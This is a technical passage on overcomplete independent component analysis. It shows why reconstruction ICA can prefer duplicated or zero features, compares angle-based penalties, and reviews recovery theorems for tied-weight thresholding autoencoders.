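Kanavati and colleagues tested this by mixing a sine wave, a square wave and a sawtooth with a non-orthogonal matrix. Linear PCA and their own improved nonlinear PCA both failed to recover the signals. FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm that whitens first, succeeded, as did a two-stage version of their method. They did not run RICA in this test, so the case against RICA itself relies on the algebra. Their analysis also assumes no more features than dimensions, so that the features can be orthogonal. When $m > n$ they cannot all be orthogonal, and the sparsity penalty determines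 which Parseval frame is selected, whether or not the data are whitened.

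## What minimises the reconstruction ICA objective when it is overcomplete

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

On whitened data, every Parseval frame gives zero reconstruction error. If the sources have unit variance, $W = A^\top$ is only one of these frames. The set of Parseval frames has dimension $mn - n(n+1)/2$, which is 145 for ten measurements and twenty sources.

The lengths of the features are almost as unrestricted as their directions. In a Parseval frame, the squared lengths add up to $n$ and none can exceed 1. *Flag manifolds, spaces of frames, and connectedness properties* (2026) restates the result that any $m$ numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to $n$ are the squared lengths of some Parseval frame. Some features can therefore be zero. For example, ten orthonormal features and ten zero features reconstruct the data as well as the twenty true columns do.

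The sparsity penalty, which has to pick out $A$ from all these frames, is a sum over features,

$$\sum_{j=1}^m G(w_j), \qquad G(w) = \mathbb{E}\,g(w^\top x),$$

and the cost $G(w_j)$ depends on the length and direction of feature $j$ alone. If one direction is cheap for one feature, it is just as cheap for a second. Only the reconstruction error links the features to each other.

Suppose the feature lengths are free and two features point the same way, $w_1 = au$ and $w_2 = bu$. Replacing them with a single feature $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,u$ and a zero feature leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, and therefore also the reconstruction error, for any data and any $\lambda$. But the penalty falls, because both $|z|$ and $\log\cosh z$ are strictly concave functions of $z^2$ that vanish at zero. Under the absolute value, for example, the penalty on two equal copies is $\sqrt2$ times the penalty on the merged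 feature. The unconstrained objective therefore never has a minimum with two parallel non-zero features, though it can easily have one where some features are zero.

Le and colleagues note in a footnote that some rows of an overcomplete $W$ may degenerate to zero, since a complete subset of the rows is enough to satisfy the reconstruction term. To prevent this, they add a "norm ball" constraint on the lengths of the rows. If the constraint holds all rows at the same length, however, two parallel features can no longer be merged, so duplicates can survive.

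### Two theorems about duplicated features

Livezey and colleagues analysed this equal-length case, with every row of $W$ scaled to unit length. The trace of $W^\top W$ is then $m$, so $W^\top W$ cannot equal the identity. The closest it can come is $(m/n)I_n$, which makes $W$ a tight frame but not a Parseval frame. (The autoencoder then outputs $(m/n)x$ instead of $x$. This is an error of scale, which does not matter for the directions.) By the lemmas of the previous section, the reconstruction error on whitened data is equivalent to what they call the L2 cost,

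$$C_{L2}(W) = \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between features $i$ and $j$. Several groups had added this cost to dictionary learning in the belief that it keeps features apart.

Their first theorem says that when $m$ is a whole multiple of $n$, the L2 cost has global minima with coherence 1. The example is an orthonormal basis repeated $m/n$ times. Each feature has $m/n - 1$ exact copies and is perpendicular to everything else, so

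$$\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2\theta_{ij} = m\Big(\frac{m}{n}-1\Big).$$

No other dictionary does better. The full sum including $i=j$ is $\|W^\top W\|_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. At most $n$ of these eigenvalues are nonzero and they add up to $m$, so their squares add up to at least $m^2/n$. Subtracting the $m$ diagonal terms gives the value above. (The shorter of Livezey and colleagues' two proofs mistakenly treats a lower bound on the largest cosine as a lower bound on every cosine, but the longer proof is sound.) *Universal Optimal Configurations for the p-Frame Potentials* (2019) credits Benedetto and Fickus with proving the underlying result from frame theory, that the minimisers of this sum are exactly the unit-length tight frames, which include a repeated basis.

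The second theorem connects these bad minima to good ones. Rotating one orthonormal set in the repeated basis rigidly, with the rest held fixed, preserves the angles within that set and within the rest. For each feature outside the set, the squared cosines with the rotated features sum to its squared length, which is 1 for every rotation. The total cost therefore stays constant while the coherence falls from 1 to a lower value.

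Their picture of this has two orthonormal bases in the plane:

$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (\cos\theta, \sin\theta),\quad (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta).$$

The L2 cost is $2\cos^2\theta + 2\sin^2\theta = 2$ at every $\theta$. The coherence is the larger of $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, so it is 1 when the bases coincide and about 0.71 when they are 45 degrees apart. Livezey and colleagues computed the second derivatives around this ring of minima and found that one direction, the rotation itself, is always flat. At $\theta = 0$ there is a second flat direction, along which the cost rises only with the fourth power of the angle. An optimiser that starts near a duplicated basis therefore has almost no gradient to move it away.

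An earlier theorem also applies when the number of features $m$ is not a whole multiple of $n$. Cahill, Mixon and Strawn (2013) proved in *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames* that the unit-length tight frames form a single connected set whenever $n \geq 2$ and $m \geq n+2$. One can therefore move from any minimum of the L2 cost to any other without raising the cost. They also showed that in a generic unit-length tight frame every $n$ of the features are linearly independent, so exact duplicates are exceptional. However, the sparsity penalty may favour exceptional frames.

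The L2 cost is not useless, though. A tight frame gives every unit direction $u$ the same total, $\sum_j (w_j^\top u)^2 = m/n$, so no direction can appear more than $m/n$ times. This lends some support to the claim of Le and colleagues that the reconstruction term prevents copied features. The same total also bounds near-duplicates. If two features have cosine $t$, the direction midway between them (after a change of sign if $t$ is negative) receives $1+|t|$ from those two alone, which means that

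$$|t| \leq \frac{m}{n} - 1.$$

With 1.5 times as many features as dimensions, the coherence cannot exceed 0.5. Exact duplicates become possible at $m = 2n$, the smallest $m$ covered by the first theorem. When $m < 2n$, equal-length RICA with a large $\lambda$ limits coherence, but it also rules out every true dictionary that is more coherent than the bound.

### Four directions in the plane, with the sparsity penalty

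The two theorems concern only the reconstruction term. The following calculation, which does not come from the literature, shows that the sparsity penalty need not select the true dictionary from those with equal reconstruction error, even when the sources are sparse.

Let $n = 2$ and $m = 4$, with true columns at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Exactly one source is active in each sample, with size 1 and a random sign, so every data point is a unit vector along a true column. If the sources at 0 and 90 degrees are equally frequent, and so are those at 45 and 135 degrees, the covariance is half the identity. Whitening would only multiply the data by $\sqrt2$, so we omit it. Let the penalty be the absolute value and $\lambda$ be large, so that $W$ is a Parseval frame.

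The true dictionary consists of the four true directions, each with length $1/\sqrt2$. If the source at 0 degrees is active, the four outputs are 0.71, 0.5, 0 and $-0.5$, and their absolute values add up to 1.707. By symmetry the total is the same for the other three sources. Now duplicate the basis at 0 and 90 degrees, again with lengths of $1/\sqrt2$. A source at 0 or 90 degrees costs 1.414, because it drives two copies of one feature and nothing else. A source at 45 or 135 degrees drives all four features by 0.5 each and costs 2. If instead we keep a single copy of that basis with unit length and set the other two features to zero, the costs are 1 and 1.414. The average penalties are:

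| Dictionary | All sources equally frequent | 0° and 90° sources make up 60% of events |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 1.707 | 1.707 |
| 0°/90° basis, duplicated | 1.707 | 1.649 |
| 45°/135° basis, duplicated | 1.707 | 1.766 |
| 0°/90° basis and two zero features | 1.207 | 1.166 |

With free lengths, the true dictionary has a much higher objective than the basis with two zero features. That basis is the best of all Parseval frames when the sources are equally frequent. Since no length $r_j$ exceeds 1, the penalty is at least $\sum_j r_j^2\,\mathbb{E}|u_j^\top x|$, where $u_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The squared lengths add up to 2 and the smallest possible $\mathbb{E}|u^\top x|$ is 0.604, so the penalty cannot be lower than 1.207. Both nonzero features lie exactly along true columns, but the other two columns are missing. The basis's advantage does not depend on a large $\lambda$,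 because shrinking both dictionaries by the same factor keeps their reconstruction errors equal and their penalties in the same proportion.

Among frames that use all four true directions, equal feature lengths give the largest penalty. If the features at 0 and 90 degrees have length $\alpha$ and those at 45 and 135 degrees have length $\beta$, with $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$, the penalty for equally frequent sources is $1.207(\alpha+\beta)$, which is largest when $\alpha = \beta$ and smallest when one of the lengths is zero.

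With equal lengths, the true dictionary ties with both duplicated bases when the sources are equally frequent, but any difference in frequency between the two pairs of sources breaks the tie. Four equal-length features in the plane form a tight frame exactly when the unit vectors at twice their angles add up to zero. Laid end to end, these vectors then form a closed chain, a link that Cahill and colleagues recall. A closed chain of four unit vectors must be a rhombus, and its opposite sides correspond to perpendicular features. So every equal-length tight frame of four features in the plane consists of two orthonormal bases, as in Livezey's picture. The penalty is then the sum of the two bases' penalties, and since neither depends on the other, both bases take the orientation with the lowest penalty. At 60 per cent, that is 0 and 90 degrees for both.

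With 60 per cent of events on one pair, whitening implies lengths of $\sqrt{0.6}$ and $\sqrt{0.4}$ for the columns of $A$, because more frequent sources have larger variance. Giving the truth these lengths lowers its penalty to 1.693, which is still more than 1.649.

The sources in the example are mutually exclusive and so not independent, but they are the limit of independent sources that are rarely active. If each source is active with a small probability $p$, two or more are active together in only a fraction of order $p$ of the samples that have any active source, so the gaps in the table remain for small enough $p$. Smoothing the penalty does not change the ordering either, because whitening makes the rare events large, and $\log\cosh$ behaves like the absolute value for large inputs. The sources are non-Gaussian and no two columns of the mixing matrix are parallel, so the matrix is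 identifiable by the theorem of Eriksson and Koivunen.

RICA is therefore not a consistent estimator of an overcomplete $A$ in general. The calculation uses the population objective and assumes perfect optimisation, so neither more data nor a better optimiser would change the result. Greater sparsity does not help either, because even a single active source causes crosstalk in a linear code, and one basis causes less crosstalk than four features do.

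### Repairs that act on lengths or on all the features together

A norm constraint rules out zero features only if it is tight enough. If it caps the squared length of each row at $c$, a Parseval frame needs at least $n/c$ non-zero rows, so all $m$ rows are guaranteed to be non-zero only when $c$ is close to $n/m$. At $c = n/m$, all rows have the same length. Livezey and colleagues effectively used this setting, since they projected every row to a fixed length during training.

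Requiring the features to have equal lengths can rule out the true mixing matrix. Suppose there are two microphones and three speakers, and the whitened columns have squared lengths $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac56$, which add up to 2 as required. Doubling the angles turns the tight-frame condition into a triangle with sides in the ratio 3:4:5, so the three columns must lie about 45, 63 and 72 degrees apart. Three features of equal length give an equilateral triangle, so they always lie 60 degrees apart. With a large $\lambda$ and equal lengths, RICA would therefore give 60 degrees for any sources with these columns. Other lengths could be prescribed instead. *Optimization and the Topology of Spaces of Parseval Frames* (2025) describes a family of energy functions whose minimisation produces Parseval frames with given lengths. But the analyst would have to know the lengths of the whitened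 columns beforehand, and they are part of what ICA is supposed to estimate.

In *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach Toward Stacked Convolutional Independent Component Analysis*, Chatzis and Kosmopoulos (2014) drop the reconstruction cost and return to a probability model. Its prior, the Indian buffet process, lets the data determine how many features are active, so a missing feature reflects an estimate of the number of sources rather than an artefact of the objective. They tested the method on recognising actions in video, where the true number of sources is unknown, so their results do not show whether that estimate is right.

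An older repair predates RICA. In *A fast algorithm for estimating overcomplete ICA bases for image windows*, Hyvärinen, Cristescu and Oja (1999) pointed out that a space of very high dimension has room for many more nearly orthogonal vectors than it has dimensions. They proposed to enforce only partial decorrelation between the components. Livezey and colleagues write the resulting update as

$$W \leftarrow \tfrac32 W - \tfrac12 WW^\top W.$$

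This update is a step of gradient descent on $\tfrac14\|WW^\top - I_m\|_F^2$, which is the L2 cost when the rows have unit length. It maps each singular value $\sigma$ of $W$ to $\tfrac32\sigma - \tfrac12\sigma^3$, and repeated updates drive $\sigma$ to 1 if it starts between 0 and $\sqrt3$. The result is a Parseval frame, possibly with duplicate rows. The update equals $W(\tfrac32 I_n - \tfrac12 W^\top W)$, so it multiplies every row by the same $n$ by $n$ matrix. Identical rows therefore stay identical, so the update cannot remove duplicates, and a zero row stays zero. If $A^\top$ is Parseval, it is a fixed point of the update.

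### Penalties on the angle between two features

The remaining repairs replace the squared cosine with some other function of the angle. The exponent 2 turns out to be a borderline case. Consider the sum of $|\cos\theta_{ij}|^p$ over all pairs of unit-length features. For $p$ below 2 and $m$ a multiple of $n$, a repeated orthonormal basis is the unique minimiser, a result that Glazyrin and Park (2019) attribute to Ehler and Okoudjou in *Repeated minimizers of p-frame energies*. They themselves proved that for $p=1$ the repeated basis is also best at every $m$ from $n$ to $2n$. An L1 cost on the cosines would therefore actively create duplicates. At $p = 2$ duplicated and well-separated frames tie. Above 2, Glazyrin and Park give a lower bound that only an equiangular tight frame attains, that is, a tight frame in which every pair of features has the same $|\cos\theta|$. Such a frame also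 reaches the Welch bound, the lowest coherence that any $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions could have:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|\cos\theta_{ij}| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

Equiangular tight frames exist only for some pairs of $m$ and $n$, and never for $m$ above $n(n+1)/2$.

Livezey and colleagues proposed the case $p=4$ as their L4 cost, along with a Coulomb cost based on the repulsion between electric charges. The ordinary Coulomb energy would push two features towards opposite directions, but a feature and its negative are the same for ICA, so they doubled the angle to make perpendicular features the cheapest. They compared both costs with the random prior of Hyvärinen and Inki (2002), who assumed in *Estimating Overcomplete Independent Component Bases for Image Windows* that the columns point in random directions and are therefore close to orthogonal. They also tried "flattened"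 versions of the Coulomb and random-prior costs, which leave out the quadratic term of the Taylor series:

$$C_{\text{flat}}(t) = C(t) - \tfrac12 C''(0)\,t^2, \qquad t = \cos\theta.$$

The printed formula lacks the factor $\tfrac12$. Without it, the cost would fall as perpendicular features moved closer together. Each total cost in the table is the sum of the pair cost over all $i \neq j$.

| Penalty | Cost of a pair with cosine $t$ | Slope for small $t$ | Cost of an exact duplicate |
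|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (RICA) | $\tfrac12t^2$ | $t$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| L4 | $\tfrac14t^4$ | $t^3$ | $\tfrac14$ |
| Coulomb | $(1-t^2)^{-1/2} - 1$ | $t$ | infinite |
| Random prior | $-\log(1-t^2)$ | $2t$ | infinite |
| Flattened Coulomb | $(1-t^2)^{-1/2} - 1 - \tfrac12t^2$ | $\tfrac32t^3$ | infinite |
| Flattened random prior | $-\log(1-t^2) - t^2$ | $2t^3$ | infinite |

Each of these penalties has a non-zero slope at every angle other than 90 degrees, so it pushes on every pair of features that is not already perpendicular, including pairs that are correct. Livezey and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer a cost that only prevents duplication and otherwise lets the data determine the features. They designed the flattened costs to come closer to this by weakening the force on nearly perpendicular pairs.

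Whether the pushes cancel depends on $A$. They cancel most readily under the L2 cost. If the columns of $A$, scaled to unit length, form a tight frame, the total L2 force on feature $i$ is proportional to $\sum_j \cos\theta_{ij}\,a_j = (m/n)\,a_i$, which points along the feature and cannot turn it. RICA's reconstruction term therefore does not turn the columns of such an $A$, which also means it does not separate duplicated bases. Flattening a cost removes its quadratic term, which exerts no turning force at such an $A$, so flattening changes the cost's pull only for dictionaries that are not tight.

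In the two-basis family, suppose the features have unit length and the objective is the average absolute output plus $\mu$ times the L4 cost. For two bases at an angle $\theta$, the L4 cost is $\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta$, which is 1 for a duplicated basis and 0.5 at 45 degrees. In the example with 60 per cent of events on one pair of sources, the true solution has a lower objective than the duplicated basis once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.17, so the L4 term can correct the global minimum. However, under the exact absolute value, the duplicated basis remains a local minimum at every $\mu$, because a small increase in $\theta$ from 0 raises the sparsity penalty in proportion to $\theta$ but lowers the L4 cost only in proportion to $\theta^2$. With a smooth sparsity penalty such as $\log\cosh$, the duplicated basis is no longer a local minimum if $\mu$ is large enough.

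That example is unusually favourable, because all the penalties are lowest at 45-degree spacing. Suppose instead that the true columns are at 0, 90, 30 and 120 degrees, all equally frequent, and that the first learned basis stays at 0 and 90 degrees while the second rotates. Without L4, the true columns and a duplicated basis give the same objective value, and any small positive $\mu$ makes the value lower for the true columns. Up to about $\mu = 0.79$, the kink in the absolute value keeps the second basis at exactly 30 degrees. At $\mu = 1$ the best angle is about 37 degrees, an error of about 7 degrees that more data would not remove. L4 can therefore remove the duplicates without shifting the estimate over some range of weights, but the limits of that range depend on the unknown $A$ and on how often each source is active. The kink also exists only because each true column here is perpendicular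 to another. Most overcomplete matrices have no perpendicular columns, and then even a small weight can shift the estimate.

The Coulomb cost rules out exact duplicates because it is infinite for them, but it still allows near-duplicates. With a weight of 0.0005 in the 60 per cent example, the best pair of bases is only about 3.5 degrees apart and still gives a lower objective than the true bases. The weight has to be slightly above 0.0009 before the true bases give the lower objective. Near-duplicates this close are as useless for estimating $A$ as exact ones, and a check for identical features would miss them.

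The random prior favours dictionaries that are more spread out than random ones. Its formula comes from the distribution of the angle between two random vectors, which concentrates near 90 degrees in high dimensions because there are more directions there. Using the formula as a penalty counts that concentration a second time. If the columns of $A$ were independent random directions, every set of directions would be equally likely, and a Bayesian would add no penalty.

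Livezey and colleagues also minimised the penalties numerically without data, for 64 features in 32 dimensions. Starting from a duplicated basis with a little noise, the L2 cost left the duplicates nearly unchanged, while L4, Coulomb and the random prior pushed the pairs apart. From random starting points, L4 gave the narrowest spread of angles and the lowest coherence. Coulomb and the random prior left more pairs almost perpendicular but also some pairs closer together, and flattening these two penalties reduced both effects. These arrangements come from the penalties alone, and nothing suggests that a true mixing matrix should have any of them. The experiment also doesn't measure how well each penalty recovers a known matrix from data.

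A penalty that ignored pairs below some threshold would avoid the pull if the threshold were above the coherence of $A$. Livezey and colleagues tried a similar "soft coherence" cost, which sums $|\cos\theta_{ij}|$ only over pairs whose squared cosine exceeds the average. They found it hard to optimise when fitting data and used it only to generate test matrices.

Even an ideal penalty of this type could not make the estimator consistent, because every penalty in the table depends only on the angles between features, which don't change when the whole dictionary rotates. In the first section's example of two microphones and three speakers, the whitened columns have equal lengths and lie 60 degrees apart, which is the best possible spacing. If the three sources are equally frequent and so sparse that only one is active at a time, the absolute outputs of the true dictionary with unit-length features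 add up to 2. Rotating the dictionary by 30 degrees makes each feature perpendicular to one column and lowers the total to about 1.73, as it did for the filters of the energy-based model. The rotated dictionary has no zero or duplicate features, and it has the same coherence and reconstruction error as the true one. It therefore has a lower objective than the true dictionary for every angle penalty at every weight, even though each of its features is 30 degrees from the nearest column.

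## Recovery theorems for tied-weight nonlinear autoencoders

The counterexamples in the last section all rely on crosstalk in a linear code. A nonlinear encoder can set this crosstalk to zero, so that the code has the same support (set of non-zero entries) as the sources.

Two nonlinearities set small responses to zero. A ReLU unit with a bias $b > 0$ outputs $\max(0,\, w_i^\top x - b)$. A hard threshold at $\theta$ passes $w_i^\top x$ unchanged if its absolute value exceeds $\theta$ and outputs zero otherwise. ReLU units suit non-negative sources because they discard negative responses, but they also subtract $b from every response they let through. The hard threshold works for both signs and does not shrink the responses it keeps. The theorems below concern autoencoders with one of these encoders, a tied decoder and squared reconstruction error as the only loss. Without a sparsity penalty,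 the threshold must produce the sparsity that the penalty $g$ encouraged in RICA.

### How a threshold finds the support

Let the columns of $A$ have unit length and coherence $\mu$. At most $k$ sources are active in a sample, with sizes between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ and mean size $\bar s$. Suppose each row $w_i$ of the encoder is already within distance $\delta$ of the true column $a_i$. The input to feature $i$ is then

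$$w_i^\top x = (w_i^\top a_i)\,s_i + \sum_{j \neq i,\ j\text{ active}} (w_i^\top a_j)\,s_j .$$

The first term is the signal. Since $w_i$ is close to $a_i$, the factor $w_i^\top a_i$ is at least $1-\delta$, so an active source contributes at least $(1-\delta)s_{\min}$. The sum is the interference. Each factor $w_i^\top a_j$ is at most $\mu + \delta$ in absolute value (the true cosine plus the error in $w_i$), and there are at most $k$ of them, so the interference is at most $k(\mu+\delta)s_{\max}$. If the interference is well below the signal, a bias between the two levels keeps the active features and sets the others to zero.

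Rangamani and colleagues set the bias at $b = 2\bar s\,k(\mu+\delta)$, which is twice the largest mean the interference can have. An active feature stays on, even with the worst possible interference, if

$$s_{\min} \;\geq\; \frac{(s_{\max} + 2\bar s)\,k(\mu+\delta)}{1-\delta}.$$

An inactive feature switches on by mistake only if the interference reaches twice its mean bound, and a standard tail bound for sums of independent bounded variables puts the probability of that below

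$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2k\bar s^2}{(s_{\max}-s_{\min})^2}\right).$$

If $s_{\max}$ is less than $2\bar s$, as it is for sources of similar size, the mistake cannot happen at all.

*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* assumes that every source is equally likely to be active, that every pair is equally likely to be active together, and that the sizes of active sources are uncorrelated. The tail bound multiplies expectations, which requires independence and not only zero correlation, but ICA already assumes independence.

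For sources of equal size, the condition on $k$ reduces to $k(\mu+\delta) \leq (1-\delta)/3$. With 200 features in 100 dimensions, the Welch bound keeps $\mu$ above 0.07, so the argument covers at most four active sources, even with a perfect encoder and the best conceivable dictionary. The condition on $k$ is stricter than it typically needs to be because it assumes that all the interference has the same sign. If the sources have random signs, most of the interference cancels, and its typical size grows with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. Arora, Ge and colleagues used this in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) to prove that a hard threshold at $s_{\min}/2$ recovers the support and the signs when $\delta$ is below a small multiple of $1/\log n$ and $k$ is below a small multiple of $1/(\mu\log n)$. For random dictionaries, this allows roughly $\sqrt n$ active sources,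 up to logarithmic factors.

Thresholding can recover the support without recovering the sources, because the code for each active feature still includes interference from the other active sources. If sources 1 and 2 are both active with size 1 and their columns have cosine 0.5, a hard threshold with exactly the right weights gives each the code 1.5. The threshold removes crosstalk from active to inactive features but leaves the crosstalk among active ones, which causes the errors in everything that follows.

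### The gradient near the true matrix

Once the support is known, the loss becomes easier to analyse. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|\hat x - x\|^2$ with respect to row $i$ is

$$\mathbf 1[\text{feature } i \text{ is on}]\;\big[(w_i^\top x - b)\,I + x\,w_i^\top\big](\hat x - x).$$

It has two parts because the weights are tied. The first comes from $w_i$ as a column of the decoder and the second from $w_i$ as a row of the encoder. The awkward factor is the indicator, which depends on $W$ and on all the sources at once. Rangamani and colleagues replace it with the indicator that source $i$ is truly active. By the support argument the two rarely differ, and the resulting error in the expected gradient is exponentially small in $k$, up to a factor polynomial in $m$. What remains involves only means, second moments and the probabilities that sources are active together, and it takes the form

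$$c_i w_i - d_i a_i + e_i ,$$

where $c_i$ and $d_i$ are nearly equal and the vector $e_i$ is small.

To make "small" precise, they let the problem grow. The number of active sources is $k = m^\beta$ and the coherence is $m^{-\xi}$. The encoder's distance from $A$ is at most of order $m^{-\beta-\nu}$, with $\beta+\nu < \xi$, and $s_{\min}/s_{\max}$ may fall no faster than $m^{-\nu}$. (They write $\nu^2$ for the positive constant $\nu$ used here.) If in addition $\beta$ is below both $\tfrac12$ and $\nu$, and the error exponent above grows fast enough, then for every feature

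$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\Big\| = o\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,\max(\bar s^2,\ \mathbb{E}s^2)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}s^2$ is the mean square of an active source and the $o$ means that the ratio of the two sides goes to zero as $m$ grows.

The factor $k/m$ makes the gradient small for a reason unrelated to recovery. A feature receives a gradient only from the samples in which it is on, about a fraction $k/m$ of the total, so even a badly wrong feature has a gradient of order $k/m$. The theorem shows that near $A$ the gradient is smaller still, and vanishes even when averaged over only those samples. But the neighbourhood also shrinks as $m$ grows. A smooth loss would behave in the same way if its minimum approached $A$ as $m$ grew but was never exactly at $A$.

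Rangamani and colleagues leave open whether the true overcomplete dictionary is a global minimum of this loss. They note that it is one when $A$ is square and orthogonal and the sources are non-negative, since with zero bias the code is then exactly $s$. One can also show that if these sources fill the whole non-negative range, zero error forces $W$ to be orthogonal and every output to be non-negative. The matrix $WA$ is then orthogonal with no negative entries, so it must be a permutation. The nonlinearity is therefore enough to find the right rotation in this case, without a sparsity penalty.

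For larger $m$ the answer is negative if training may also adjust the biases. Take any orthonormal basis $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, let the rows of $W$ be $u_1, -u_1, \ldots, u_n, -u_n$, and set the biases to zero. For every direction $u_j$, one unit of the pair passes the positive part of $u_j^\top x$ and the other the negative part, so

$$W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = \sum_j (u_j^\top x)\,u_j = x$$

for any data whatever. With $m = 2n$ features of unit length, the reconstruction error is therefore zero at every such basis, while at the true $A$, with the bias needed for support recovery, it is positive. A theorem about this loss can only be local, or must constrain the biases.

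### Descent from a good start

The convergence theorem in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* requires every column of the starting matrix to lie within a small multiple of $1/\log n$ of its true column. The columns of $A$ must be spread fairly evenly over the space, in the sense that the largest singular value of $A$ is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, and $m$ may exceed $n$ only by a constant factor. With the rows rescaled to unit length after each step, the squared distance from the truth obeys

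$$\|W_{t+1} - A^\top\|_F^2 \;\leq\; (1-\tau)\,\|W_t - A^\top\|_F^2 + R,$$

with $\tau$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The first term shrinks by a constant factor at every step, which optimisation theorists call linear convergence. The second term does not shrink. After many steps the bound settles at $R/\tau$, and $R$ depends on the sources:

| Sources | Encoder | Order of the leftover $R$ |
|---|---|---|
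| One active at a time, size 1 | ReLU or hard threshold | close to zero (a high power of $1/n$) |
| Up to $k$ active, random signs | hard threshold, no bias | $mk^2/n^2$ |
| Up to $k$ active, non-negative | ReLU or hard threshold | $k^3/m$ |

Spread over $m$ columns, the signed figure means an error of order $k/n$ in each. The non-negative figure is less certain. In the paper's appendix, crosstalk can disturb each column's update by up to $k/\sqrt m$ times the size of the signal. Squaring this and summing over the $m$ columns, as the proof does in the signed case, gives $k^2$, not $k^3/m$. With either figure, non-negative sources are harder to recover because their interference has a positive mean and does not cancel.

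Training must start with columns very close to those of $A$. For $n = 1000$, the distance $1/\log n$ is about 0.14, or 8 degrees, and the allowed distance is this times an unspecified small constant. Among 2,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, even the closest to a given column is typically more than 80 degrees away. Arora and colleagues give a separate algorithm that finds a close enough start by reweighting the data with pairs of samples, but ordinary autoencoder training has no such step. In the paper's simulations, training from random starts reduced the loss but did not recover $A$.

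The proof rests on a condition that Arora and colleagues introduced for algorithms of this kind. Let $g$ be the direction of the step for one column, currently at $w$ and aiming for $a$. Suppose that

$$g^\top(w - a) \;\geq\; \alpha\|w-a\|^2 + \gamma\|g\|^2 - \epsilon$$

for some positive $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The condition says that stepping against $g$ brings $w$ closer to $a$, except for an error $\epsilon$. Expanding the square shows that a step of size $\eta \leq 2\gamma$ gives

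$$\|w_{\text{new}} - a\|^2 \;\leq\; (1-2\alpha\eta)\,\|w-a\|^2 + 2\eta\epsilon ,$$

so the squared distance falls geometrically until it is about $\epsilon/\alpha$. The direction $g$ need not be the gradient of the loss that the algorithm nominally minimises. It only has to point roughly the right way.

*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* uses an approximate gradient in its proof because ReLU and the hard threshold have no derivative at the switching point, where the hard threshold also jumps. The approximation treats the derivative of the activation as 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. Each step uses the expectation of this gradient over the true data distribution, as if infinitely many fresh samples were available. The paper leaves the finite-sample analysis to later work.

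### Why the ReLU biases have to shrink

With a hard threshold the theorem needs no bias. With ReLU units it has two conflicting requirements, which are easiest to see when one source at a time is active with size 1. Let $\lambda = w_i^\top a_i$, which approaches 1 as $w_i$ approaches $a_i$. The expected step direction for feature $i$ is proportional to

$$(\lambda - b)^2\,w_i - \lambda\,a_i .$$

This points from $a_i$ towards $w_i$, as required above, only if $(\lambda-b)^2$ is close to $\lambda$. Near the end of training, when $\lambda$ is nearly 1, $b$ must therefore be nearly zero. But support recovery requires $b$ to be larger than the current error in $w_i$, or inactive features will switch on. A constant bias can't meet both requirements throughout training. The paper therefore starts with $b = 1/\log n$ and divides it by a constant after each step, so that it falls in proportion to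 the error.

For a single active source, the difficulty is partly an artifact of the proof. The problematic term lies along $w_i$, so rescaling the row to unit length removes it. The new row is a positive combination of $w_i$ and $a_i$, so it turns towards $a_i$ even if $b$ stays fixed, as long as the support is correct.

When several sources can be active, shrinking the biases creates a problem that rescaling cannot solve. The bias must exceed both the error in $w_i$ and the crosstalk, which for a fixed overcomplete $A$ remains even when $W$ is exactly right. If $A$ has more than $2n$ columns, some pair of them has a positive cosine, because at most $2n$ vectors in $n$ dimensions can have no positive cosine between any two of them. Once $b$ falls below that cosine times the size of one column's source, that source activates the other column's feature as well as its own. The theorem avoids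 this by assuming $\mu \leq \delta/k$, which can hold at the start, when $\delta$ is of order $1/\log n$, but fails once the error, and the bias with it, has fallen below about $k\mu$. For one fixed matrix, the ReLU argument therefore describes progress only down to an error of about $k\mu$, where the shrinking schedule has to stop.

### The error that more data does not remove

Neither form of $R$ contains the number of samples $N$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and its bound on the distance from $A$ is still positive, so it does not establish consistency.

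Arora and colleagues bound the error of an algorithm that encodes each sample with a hard threshold, as a tied autoencoder does, and then updates the decoder with a simple rule. The guaranteed error per column is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ with about $mk$ fresh samples per step (up to logarithmic factors) and falls to order $k/n$ with infinitely many. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 9$, ignoring constants, unlimited data reduce the guaranteed error from 0.03 to 0.0009.

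Their analysis also identifies the source of the remaining error. Let $q_i$ be the probability that source $i$ is active and $q_{ij}$ the probability that $i$ and $j$ are active together. The expected update of column $i$ is proportional to

$$(w_i^\top a_i)\,w_i - a_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{q_{ij}}{q_i}\,(w_j^\top a_i)\,w_j .$$

Only $\epsilon_i$ keeps the update from vanishing at $w_i = a_i$. At the true matrix, the update is a weighted sum of the neighbouring columns. When sources $i$ and $j$ are active together, part of source $i$ leaks into the code of feature $j$, and the decoder reconstructs that part a second time along $w_j$. This leaves less for column $i$ to reconstruct in the direction of $w_j$, so the update rotates $w_i$ away from $w_j$. The length of $\epsilon_i$ is at most the squared largest singular value of $W$, of order $m/n$, times the largest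 $q_{ij}/q_i$, of order $k/m$, which gives the $k/n$ in the theorem.

If the unit-length columns of $A$ form a tight frame and all pairs are equally likely to fire together, the sum in $\epsilon_i$ is a multiple of $a_i$ when $W = A^\top$, so it changes the column's length but not its direction. The same cancellation made the L2 cost harmless to tight frames. For other dictionaries, the terms that would turn the column do not cancel.

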